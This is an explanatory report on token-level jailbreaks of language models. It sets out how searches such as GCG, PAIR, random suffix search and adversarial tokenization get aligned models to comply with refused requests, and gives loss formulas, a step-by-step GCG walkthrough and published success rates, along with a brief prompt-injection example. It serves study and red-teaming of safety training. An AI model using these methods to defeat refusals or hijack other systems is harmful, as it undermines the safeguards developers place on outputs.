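# Token-level jailbreaks: attacks that search over tokens, and their use in testing the safety training of language models

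## Background: tokens, safety training and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, usually as role-plays or false excuses. A program searches for token-level jailbreaks by swapping tokens, the small units of text that the model reads, and keeping the swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. Researchers took the idea from attacks on image classifiers, and since 2023 they have used it to test how well safety training resists deliberate attacks.

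### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The vocabulary can be large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens for the two models it documents, which the company released for download in August 2025.

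Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they produce those steps in the same way.

The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, … yₖ for the tokens of the answer:

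p(y₁ … yₖ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Suppose the input is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "It is Paris.", cut into four tokens counting the full stop. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 (invented numbers), multiplying them gives a probability of 0.342 for the whole answer. Researchers usually take the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 1.07, which turns the product into a sum and gives a "loss" that falls as the answer becomes more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this loss to define their attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker picks the opening words of a compliant answer, then searches for an input that lowers their loss.

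Each factor in the product depends on the tokens before it, so changing the first word of an answer changes the probability of everything that follows. In standard models, the last step of the computation gives every token a probability above zero. Even an answer that the developers worked to discourage therefore has some probability, however tiny, which an attacker can measure and try to raise.

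### The chat template

In pre-training, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The resulting "base" model may continue a question with more text instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows, gives the example of a base model asked for the capital of France. It might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. Training on pairs of instructions and answers teaches the model to reply that the capital is Paris.

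The model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. A chat template makes that sequence look like a conversation. It is a fixed format that wraps each message in special marker tokens. One example appears both in Lambert's book and in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models. The developer wants a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a marker that opens the system's turn, then the developer's instruction, then a marker for the user's turn and the question. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. In Hugging Face's run, the model explains in pirate speech that helicopters are not food. If the template leaves out the last marker, the model may add to the user's message instead of replying to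 it.

The user of an ordinary chatbot writes only one part of the model's input. The developer's instructions come before the user's message, and the template's markers surround it. Zou and colleagues designed their attack to work within this limit, so their search may change only tokens that the user could have typed.

Developers try to give the parts different weight. OpenAI trained its two models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, when they conflict. But the models learned this ranking from examples of conflict, and all the messages still arrive as one sequence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, traces many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. It compares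 the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Someone who runs the model on their own machine does not have this limit and can write every part of the sequence, including the first words of the assistant's turn. Writing those first words is called prefilling. Hugging Face presents prefilling as a convenient way to get a reply in a particular data format, because a model given the format's opening characters continues in that format. An attacker can also use it to write past the point where a refusal would have begun.

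### How a model learns to refuse

Training text scraped from the internet contains a good deal of objectionable material, and a base model can continue that text as well as any other. Developers mostly deal with this problem in post-training, the phases after pre-training, which Lambert sorts into three kinds. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference fine-tuning moves it towards answers that people like better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

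Refusals fit easily into the first two. A developer can put harmful requests among the examples, each paired with a polite refusal. For preference fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would choose. When the request is harmful, the refusal should win. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. In symbols, it maximizes the average of

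r(x, y) − β × D

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to request x, D measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because a model that chases the score too hard gets worse in other ways. The upshot for refusals is that post-training shifts probability from compliant answers to refusals, in a model that it otherwise tries to leave much as it was.

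For its 2025 models, OpenAI also used "deliberative alignment", in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The company filtered the pre-training text as well, especially to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Zou and colleagues describe current methods as after-the-fact repair of models that can already produce harmful content. That description fits refusal training, but it fits filtering less well, since a prompt cannot easily draw out information the model never learned.

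Refusal training works very well against plain requests. On OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, a grading model found at least 96.7% of the larger model's answers acceptable in every category, and 100% in both categories of advice on illegal acts. OpenAI plans to stop publishing the test because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. On a harder set, built to resemble long, real-world conversations, the figure for non-violent illegal acts fell to 69.2%. OpenAI's description of that set gives no sign that it includes attacks found by search.

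Papers on jailbreaks call a model with this training "aligned". The word also has a much broader meaning, covering AI systems whose behaviour fits human values in general. Zou and colleagues say in a footnote that they use it only for a model that its developers have tried to stop from generating harmful content, and this report does the same. An aligned model in this sense may still flatter its users or get its facts wrong.

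### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and altered weights

Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Read literally, that includes failed attempts, but researchers who say they have found a jailbreak normally mean one that worked. The stricter usage is more convenient, so here a jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse.

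Two other attacks are often mentioned alongside jailbreaks. The first is prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study that broke twelve published defences, distinguishes it from jailbreaking by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize a web page of recipes where the page's owner has hidden a line telling the assistant to recommend one brand of olive oil. The user then gets a doctored summary. The damage can be much worse if the assistant can send email or delete files.

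Terms vary. Vassilev and colleagues call the olive-oil case "indirect" prompt injection, and reserve "direct" prompt injection for a user who overrides the developer's instructions, a category that overlaps with jailbreaking. The distinction between user and outsider is more useful here because it determines what counts as success. A user succeeds by getting forbidden content, and an outsider by hijacking the model's task. The search methods work for both kinds of attack, and Nasr and colleagues used the same families of attack for both.

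A second technique related to jailbreaking is altering the model. Anyone who holds a model's parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Vassilev and colleagues list this as "fine-tuning circumvention". A jailbreak changes only the input. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune its downloadable models to bypass their refusals, and that it could not then revoke access. Before release, it trained a copy of the larger model in this way, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, to see what an attacker could get out of it. It reports that the approach "can be highly effective". This is a problem for testing downloadable models with jailbreaks, because an attacker who can remove the refusals has less need to search for a way around them.

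### From images to text

Searching for inputs that make a model fail is older than chatbots. An adversarial example is an input modified so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers studied such inputs for spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute them for neural networks and other classifiers. An image can be altered so that it looks unchanged to a person but the classifier assigns it to whatever category the attacker chose.

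The method relies on the fact that an image is a grid of numbers that can change by small amounts. Calculus gives the attacker a gradient, which states for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the classifier's error, and how steeply. The simplest recipe, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient)

Every pixel of the image x changes by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error. Changing one pixel has almost no effect, but the changes add up across many pixels because they all increase the error. Stronger versions repeat the step many times while keeping the total change within a set bound. Attackers have also altered physical objects, using black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. Vassilev and colleagues report that a single computed pattern can fool a classifier on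 most images, and that a pattern computed on one classifier often fools others. Both findings foreshadowed the work on language models.

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, which means that the attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, by whether a service returns token probabilities along with the text or only the text. An attacker can use the probabilities to tell whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding.

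With white-box access, attacks on undefended image classifiers almost always succeed. For years the same approach worked poorly on text, because a token can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along the gradient gives numbers that match no token. The nearest real token may be too far away for the gradient's prediction to hold.

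Trying every possible string is also infeasible, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. With the 201,088-token vocabulary of OpenAI's 2025 models, there are about 10¹⁰⁶ possible strings of twenty tokens.

Jailbreaks are easier than image attacks in one respect, because they don't have to be hidden. An image attack has to make changes too small for a person to notice, but in a jailbreak the attacker is the person typing, so the added text can look as odd as it likes. Even so, Zou and colleagues note that as late as 2023 some researchers reported that automatic search had failed to give them reliable attacks on language models. The method Zou and colleagues introduced, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG),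 worked much better by using the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens and then testing the suggestions on the model.

Progress since then has been uneven. It is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the attack produced a harmful answer. The ASR depends heavily on the judge. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues observed that automated attacks typically stayed well below 100% even on undefended language models, whereas image attacks succeed nearly every time on undefended models. That October, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. They found that these attacks were slow and needed a lot of computation, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely did better.

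## What makes a jailbreak token-level

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, sorted jailbreaks into two classes, and many later papers use the same names. A prompt-level jailbreak is a meaningful prompt that works on a model much as social engineering works on people, for example through role-play or a false claim of authority. A token-level jailbreak is made by optimizing the set of tokens that the model receives. According to the paper, prompt-level jailbreaks take a lot of human creativity and labour, while token-level ones take hundreds of thousands of queries and often make no sense to a reader.

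Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all requests for pancake recipes. An attacker might pose as a nervous cook on the first day at a hotel who will lose the job without a recipe. Or the attacker might make the request plainly and use a program to try thousands of token strings after it, keeping whichever make the answer more likely to begin with "Here is a pancake recipe".

The cook's plea and the program's string differ in four respects: what the attacker varies (meaning or tokens), who or what does the searching (a person, another model or an algorithm), what access to the target the search needs, and whether a person can read the result. The original descriptions of the two classes don't separate these differences, but they need not occur together. Chao and colleagues' own attack, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), produces prompt-level jailbreaks with no person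 in the loop.

| | Manual jailbreak | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Wording and framing | Wording and framing | Individual tokens in a suffix |
| Who searches | A person | An attacker model | An algorithm guided by gradients |
| Access to the target | Text outputs | Text outputs | Parameters and gradients |
| Readable result | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Manual jailbreaks and PAIR differ in only one row of the table. "Manual" only describes who wrote the prompt, and most manual jailbreaks are also prompt-level, although *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) lists manual, token-level and prompt-level attacks as three separate classes.

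### PAIR and its comparison with GCG

PAIR sets one language model to work on another. The attacker model's instructions name the goal and suggest a line of persuasion: role-play, a logical appeal or an endorsement by some authority. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
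4. If it doesn't, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go back to the attacker model, which assesses the attempt and writes a new prompt.

In the pancake example, the attacker model might start with the nervous cook prompt and, after receiving a refusal, ask for a scene from a novel in which the heroine recites her grandmother's recipe. The attacker model has the full history of attempts, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

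Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so PAIR never used more than 90 queries on a request. Most of the successes came in the first or second round, and in very long conversations the attacker model got stuck in a loop. This suggests that refinement contributes less than PAIR's name implies, and that much of its success comes from trying many different openings. Role-play was by far the most effective line of persuasion, producing 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chatbot from 2023.

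The comparison of PAIR with GCG used 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of them and GCG on 56%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta with much heavier safety training, the rates were 4% and 2%. Ten popular hand-written templates had an average success rate of 56% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2. A successful PAIR attack took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and 56 against Llama-2, while GCG used about 256,000 queries per request.

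That gap in queries is real, but the counts overstate it. The GCG figure is a whole budget, 500 steps with 512 candidate strings each, whereas PAIR stops at its first success and its average leaves out the failures. The queries also differ in kind. GCG scores a candidate string by how likely it makes the target opening, while PAIR has the target write an answer of up to 150 tokens and calls two other models as well. The gap in running time is smaller, at 34 seconds for PAIR on Vicuna against 1.8 hours for GCG on a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 190 to 1. That ratio still somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage, since its models ran on other people's servers, but PAIR takes much less computation than GCG.

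Comparisons of GCG, a token-level attack, with PAIR, a prompt-level attack, don't establish that either class of attack is more successful in general. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both on six newer open-weight models. PAIR had the higher success rate on four of them, including Qwen2.5-7B (29.5% to 6.5%), and GCG had the higher rate on the other two, including Llama-3-8B (35% to 15%). On Llama-2-7B-Chat, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 56% for GCG and 48% for PAIR, where Chao and colleagues had found 2% and 4%. Chu and colleagues used a different judge and different questions, which were easier to get answered. Llama 3 complied with 39% of them when asked plainly.

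### One attack, four labels

Later authors have drawn the line between token-level and prompt-level attacks in different places, and they classify AutoDAN, an attack from 2023, differently. AutoDAN aims for readable text and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of prompts and keeps the best-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues class it as prompt-level. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, class it as token-level. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, mark it as both. Chu and colleagues use neither term and call it "heuristic-based".

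Some of the disagreement comes from treating one of the four respects as a stand-in for the others. Wang and colleagues describe token-level attacks as typically white-box and prompt-level attacks as generally black-box. Ahmed and colleagues say that token-level attacks require gradients. But *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the classes by the level at which the attacker builds the input, and allows a token-level attack to use gradients, rules of thumb or plain queries. This broader definition fits the evidence better, because some token searches work without gradients.

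Pratap and colleagues instead classify attacks by the text they produce. They group PAIR with GCG because, they argue, automated attacks produce statistically odd strings, often in a suffix. This seems wrong for PAIR, whose prompts mostly pass for ordinary language. Chao and colleagues tested both attacks against a filter that blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

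Pratap and colleagues offer a useful test for the opposite class, which they call semantic jailbreaks. The text must be fluent, and removing a short run of tokens must never be enough to neutralize it. Deleting a GCG suffix leaves the plain request, which the model refuses. The nervous cook's letter, however, keeps most of its story when a phrase is deleted. By this test PAIR's role-plays look semantic, whatever label the same paper gives them.

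Chu and colleagues sort attacks by how they produce their prompts. They put GCG and PAIR in one "feedback-based" class because both use the result of one attempt to choose the next. This is a fair way to study search methods, but it hides the difference that the perplexity filter detected. Xu and colleagues use a more practical comparison, with separate columns for the level of the text, the access an attack needs, whether it uses feedback from the target, and whether a person or a program does most of the writing. An attack can then be listed as both token-level and black-box, or as both prompt-level and automatic.

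### Hard cases

A token-level attack does not need gradients. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion wrote a prompt template by hand and had a program add a suffix, changing tokens at random and keeping the changes that made the target opening more likely. This method requires only the probabilities of output tokens. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) reports that the template and suffix together can reach a 100% success rate on a standard set of 50 harmful requests.

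It is harder to say how much of that success comes from the tokens. Chu and colleagues note that searches of this type usually need a human-written starting prompt to narrow the search. In their tests, the PromptGuard filter reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, which they attribute to how similar the attack's prompts are to one another. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) lists the attack as token-based, while Xu and colleagues label it both token-level and prompt-level. Using both labels is more accurate, because the template is a manual jailbreak and a token search produces the suffix.

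A token search can also produce readable text. In Wang and colleagues' attack, a language model first writes a fictional dialogue and rephrases the request to match it. A program then swaps words for synonyms and inserts extra tokens, guided by the target's internal activations. It favours edits that make those activations look less like ones that lead to a refusal, and discards edits that stray too far from the original meaning. Gibberish is therefore common in token-level jailbreaks when nothing in the search penalizes it, but it does not define them.

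*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search over words. Its program edits the request by replacing a word with a synonym, adding a modifier, deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. It sends each version to the target model, and a small model scores the answer for harmfulness. The ten highest-scoring versions go through to the next round. The search uses no gradients, token probabilities, attacker model or target opening for the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single prompt from each search succeeded for 66% of requests, compared with 30% for GCG. The figure rises to 80% if success with any of the 25 best prompts counts. The loop of small edits and scores closely resembles a token search, but it edits words, which may span several tokens. A dictionary of synonyms also limits many of the replacements, so meaning constrains the search from the start.

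All these attacks change the text, but *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) changes only how the text is divided into tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer always splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. A model trained only on the standard split can still largely interpret the other one. The attack starts from the standard split of a harmful request, tries small changes to the boundaries, and keeps the one that makes a compliant opening to the answer most likely. Geh and colleagues rated the answers from 0 to 1 for compliance and usefulness. On a small Llama 3 model, the plain requests averaged 0.023, GCG 0.073 and the altered splits 0.275. On a small Gemma 2 model, GCG scored slightly higher than the altered splits, at 0.170 to 0.150.

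The method of Geh and colleagues is arguably as purely token-level as an attack can be, because it searches only over tokens. They call it "fundamentally different" from searching for tokens to add, and it does look different to a person, who sees only the bare request. In practice, the attacker must be able to submit raw tokens, because a service that accepts only text will split the text in the standard way.

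In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) change embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model, instead of the tokens themselves. Their program adjusts the embeddings in small steps along the gradient, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. The altered embeddings match no token, so they cannot be typed, and an attacker needs white-box access to feed them to the model. When Li and colleagues replaced each altered embedding with the nearest real token, they recovered the original request exactly on all four models they tested, and that plain request does not work as an attack.

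The opposite problem arises when an attack depends on a token that nobody searched for. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) report that one extra space at the end of the chat template, after the marker for the assistant's turn, could stop a model from refusing. They discovered this through an error in another experiment. On Vicuna-7B, the space raised the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase from 3% to 100%. On Llama-2-7B, the share stayed at 0%. When they used GCG to search for other single tokens, most of the tokens it found worked less well than punctuation marks they had tried by hand. They present the space as a way to probe models rather than a practical attack. Adding it requires access to the template, which users of ordinary chatbots don't have.

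Finally, Rando and Vaiter removed the request. Their program starts with 100 exclamation-mark tokens and replaces them one at a time. At each step it tries five random substitutes and keeps the best if it makes a harmful target opening more likely. The finished input is entirely nonsense. The success rate ranged from 52% on Gemma-7B to 90% on Mistral-7B. This count is generous because an attack succeeded if any string during the search drew an answer with the highest scores for both harmfulness and coherence. Successful searches took between about 18,000 and 49,000 evaluations on average, depending on the model, far more than a suffix search that begins with a template. Rando and Vaiter present the method as a way to diagnose what safety training has missed, not as a realistic attack.

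### A working definition

A token-level jailbreak is one found by a search procedure that varies the input's tokens and keeps the variants that score better, whether or not the result reads as language. Because any rewording changes some tokens, the definition also requires that the options at each step come from the model's vocabulary, or from the possible ways of splitting the text into tokens, rather than from wording that a person or a model proposes as persuasive. GCG, random search for a suffix, and Geh and colleagues' altered splits meet this definition. PAIR doesn't, because a model proposes its wording, and neither do Li and colleagues' embeddings, because they change no tokens. The access an attack needs and the readability of its result are still worth reporting, but they don't determine whether it is token-level.

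Some cases are borderline. AutoDAN and Wang and colleagues' edited dialogues combine a search over small pieces of text with prompts that a person or a model has composed, so it makes more sense to label the parts separately than to classify the whole. ECHO uses the right kind of search, but its synonyms come from a dictionary of meanings. The extra space changes a token but involves hardly any search, so it technically falls outside the definition, although it may well exploit the same weakness as a suffix. Rando and Vaiter's strings are clearly token-level, but it is unclear whether they are jailbreaks, because a jailbreak makes a model comply with a request and these inputs contain none. The attacker's goal enters only through the target opening, which guides the search and never appears in the prompt.

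## How an algorithm searches for the tokens

### The loss and the target opening

Nearly every early attempt in a token search ends in a refusal, so the search needs a score that separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt. GCG and most of its successors use the probability of a target opening, the first words of a compliant answer. Write q for the request, s for the suffix and t for the target opening. The search looks for the suffix that minimizes

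L(s) = −log p(t | q, s)

The input also includes the chat template and any developer's instructions, which stay fixed. Suppose a model refuses to give pancake recipes, q asks for one, and t is "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". A suffix that raises the probability of t from one in a million to one in a hundred lowers the loss from 13.8 to 4.6. The model would most likely refuse both times, even though the search has made a lot of progress.

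Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting an opening of this form instead of a complete answer. First, there are many acceptable pancake recipes, and the model may give a much higher probability to one the attacker didn't think of. Second, a complete recipe fits only one request, whereas the opening can be adapted to any request, which they needed because their suffixes were meant to work on many requests. Besides, an attacker who could write out the full answer would have little reason to ask the model for it.

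If the target were only the first word, "Sure", the search could find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", which would make "Sure" more likely without producing a recipe. The target therefore repeats the request in affirmative form.

The attack then depends on the model continuing as it began. Zou and colleagues found that it usually did, but *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes answers that start with the target opening and then turn into a refusal. The loss only approximates what the attacker wants, and some of the largest later gains came from changing the loss rather than from searching more efficiently.

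### Why the search is hard

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. GCG can't try them all, so it keeps one suffix and improves it by swapping one token at a time. Each position in the suffix is a "coordinate", the C in GCG.

There are too many swaps to test them all, even when only one token changes at a time. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible swaps at each step, and finding the exact loss for each one requires running the model. Testing them all would take 320 million runs over 500 steps, whereas GCG uses 256,000.

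The search is also "greedy", meaning it takes the best swap it has found at each step. It can therefore get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help.

### One step of GCG

GCG uses the gradient to decide which swaps to test. A model begins by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying the table of all embeddings by a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 entries with a 1 for the current token and 0s elsewhere. The entries can only be 0 or 1, but GCG treats them as if they could vary smoothly, so it can calculate how the loss would change if any token's entry at any position increased slightly.

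Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, show what this calculation amounts to. If u is the current token at some position and v is a possible replacement, then

new loss ≈ old loss + G · (e_v − e_u)

where e_u and e_v are the two embeddings and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In other words, the method assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from one token to the other.

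With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, a step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the current input and compute the gradient. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for all 640,000 swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these at random. For each one, make a copy of the suffix with that single token replaced, and run the model to get the exact loss.
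4. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The search repeats this 500 times, and the 256,000 evaluations account for nearly all the computation.

The published algorithm compares the 512 copies with one another but not with the suffix they came from. If all of them are worse than the old suffix, it still adopts the best one, and the loss goes up. This may sometimes help the search continue when it would otherwise get stuck.

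### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model tends to answer "No" when asked whether it likes pancakes, and an algorithm searches for a two-token suffix that makes it answer "Yes". The vocabulary has five tokens, and each embedding is a single number instead of a list of thousands: "!" is 0, "please" is 1, "lemon" is 2, "seven" is 4 and "blue" is −1. The suffix starts as two exclamation marks. The probability of "Yes" is then 0.10, which gives a loss of 2.30.

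Suppose the gradient is −0.4 at the first position and −0.3 at the second. The estimated change in the loss is the gradient times the distance moved. Putting "seven" in the first position moves the embedding from 0 to 4, so the estimate is −0.4 × 4 = −1.6. If the shortlist has room for two tokens at each position, "seven" and "lemon" make it at both. That leaves four swaps, and the search draws three of them to test:

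| Swap | Estimated loss | Actual probability of "Yes" | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seven" in first position | 0.70 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| "lemon" in first position | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| "lemon" in second position | 1.70 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The swap that the gradient ranks first makes "Yes" less likely than before. GCG tests all three swaps, so it still finds the best one, which the gradient ranks last. The suffix becomes "! lemon", and the next step computes new gradients from it.

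The estimate for "seven" is so far off because a gradient measures the slope at the current token, and "seven" is a long way from that token. The shortlist can also leave out good swaps. Suppose "please" in the second position would have raised the probability to 0.35. Because "please" is close to "!", its estimated gain is small, and the search never tests it.

Real gradients are misleading in much the same way. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with their ranking by actual change in loss, and measured an agreement of 0.044 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The order within the shortlist therefore carries almost no information, and GCG relies heavily on the exact evaluations that follow. The gradient may still be useful for choosing the shortlist, since the comparison covered only tokens that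 were already on it.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used one gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap several years before GCG. Its target was a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them by topic. The attack represented a change from letter a to letter b as a vector with −1 in the place for a and +1 in the place for b, and estimated the change's effect from the gradient in that direction. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

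HotFlip saves a lot of computation because it uses a single backward pass instead of running the classifier separately for every letter at every position in the text. To make several changes, it keeps a handful of the most promising altered texts and changes each of them further. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of test stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence.

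It worked much less well on whole words. To preserve the meaning of the text, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two such replacements, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. GCG doesn't need these restrictions because a jailbreak suffix has no original meaning to preserve.

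Three years before GCG, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a similar search in *AutoPrompt* to find out what a language model had learned in pre-training, without training it any further. Their program added a few "trigger" tokens to a fill-in-the-blank prompt and searched for the triggers that made the right answer most likely. For judging whether a film review was positive, the best triggers it found for a model called RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With prompts of this kind, which look like nonsense, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt written by hand.

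AutoPrompt also added the second half of the GCG step. HotFlip picks its changes by the gradient estimate, while AutoPrompt uses the estimate only to make a shortlist and then runs the model with each token on it. But AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG shortlists tokens at all positions and compares swaps across them. In the pancake example, AutoPrompt might have chosen the first position, where the best token it could have found was "lemon", with a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.30.

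The only important difference between the two search algorithms is how they distribute the tokens they test across positions. For the same 512 evaluations, GCG tests about 26 tokens at each position on average, while AutoPrompt tests all 512 at a single position. Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor" and report that it had a surprisingly large effect, but they don't explain why. A plausible reason is that at any given step, changing the token at most positions helps little, so a search that picks one position in advance often makes little progress.

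### Searching between the tokens

Other methods use continuous relaxation instead of swapping tokens. They replace the choice of a token with numbers that can change gradually, improve those numbers by gradient descent, and convert the result back into tokens at the end. This is closer to how attacks on images work.

GBDA, short for Gradient-based Distributional Attack, comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). It searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. The distribution is a table Θ with a row for each position and a column for each token, so a 20-token suffix for Llama-2 needs 640,000 numbers. To feed a sample from it to the model while keeping everything smooth, GBDA computes a weight for each token j at each position i:

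w_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_k exp((Θ_ik + g_ik) / T)

Here g is random noise and T is the temperature. At a high temperature the model receives a blend of many tokens' embeddings, and as T falls the blend approaches a single token. The original loss also has terms that reward fluent text and similarity to the starting text, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on a competition to find hidden triggers in models. When the optimization ends, the attacker draws real tokens from the final distribution.

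PEZ, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues published in 2023, stays closer to real tokens. It keeps a set of adjustable embeddings. At every step, it finds the real tokens nearest to them, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the adjustable embeddings.

Both methods can fail because a blend of embeddings that works well may not be near any string of real tokens that works at all. Jia and colleagues remark that this gap is larger in large language models.

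### The white-box results of 2023

Zou and colleagues compared the four methods on two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each method had 500 steps to adjust 20 tokens. The comparison had two parts, with 100 cases each. In the first, the attack added a suffix to a harmful request and succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. In the second, the searched tokens made up the user's whole message, and the attack succeeded only if the model produced a particular harmful string word for word. These strings averaged 16 tokens.

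| Method | Vicuna: requests | Vicuna: exact strings | Llama-2: requests | Llama-2: exact strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 25% | 45% | 3% |
| GCG | 99% | 88% | 56% | 57% |

GCG's lead over AutoPrompt on requests is modest, at 56% to 45%. With 100 cases each, that difference is about one and a half standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent, so chance could account for much of it. On Vicuna, both methods were close to the maximum. The results on exact strings are much stronger evidence for GCG, since a gap of 57% to 3% is too large to be luck.

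Eliciting exact strings tests the search more directly than eliciting answers to requests. An attack that seeks an answer only has to get the model to start complying, because the model then completes the answer itself. For an exact string, the attack has to make the model choose each of about 16 tokens, so any weakness in the optimizer shows up as a failure. AutoPrompt's average loss on the strings with Llama-2 was 0.9, compared with 0.3 for GCG.

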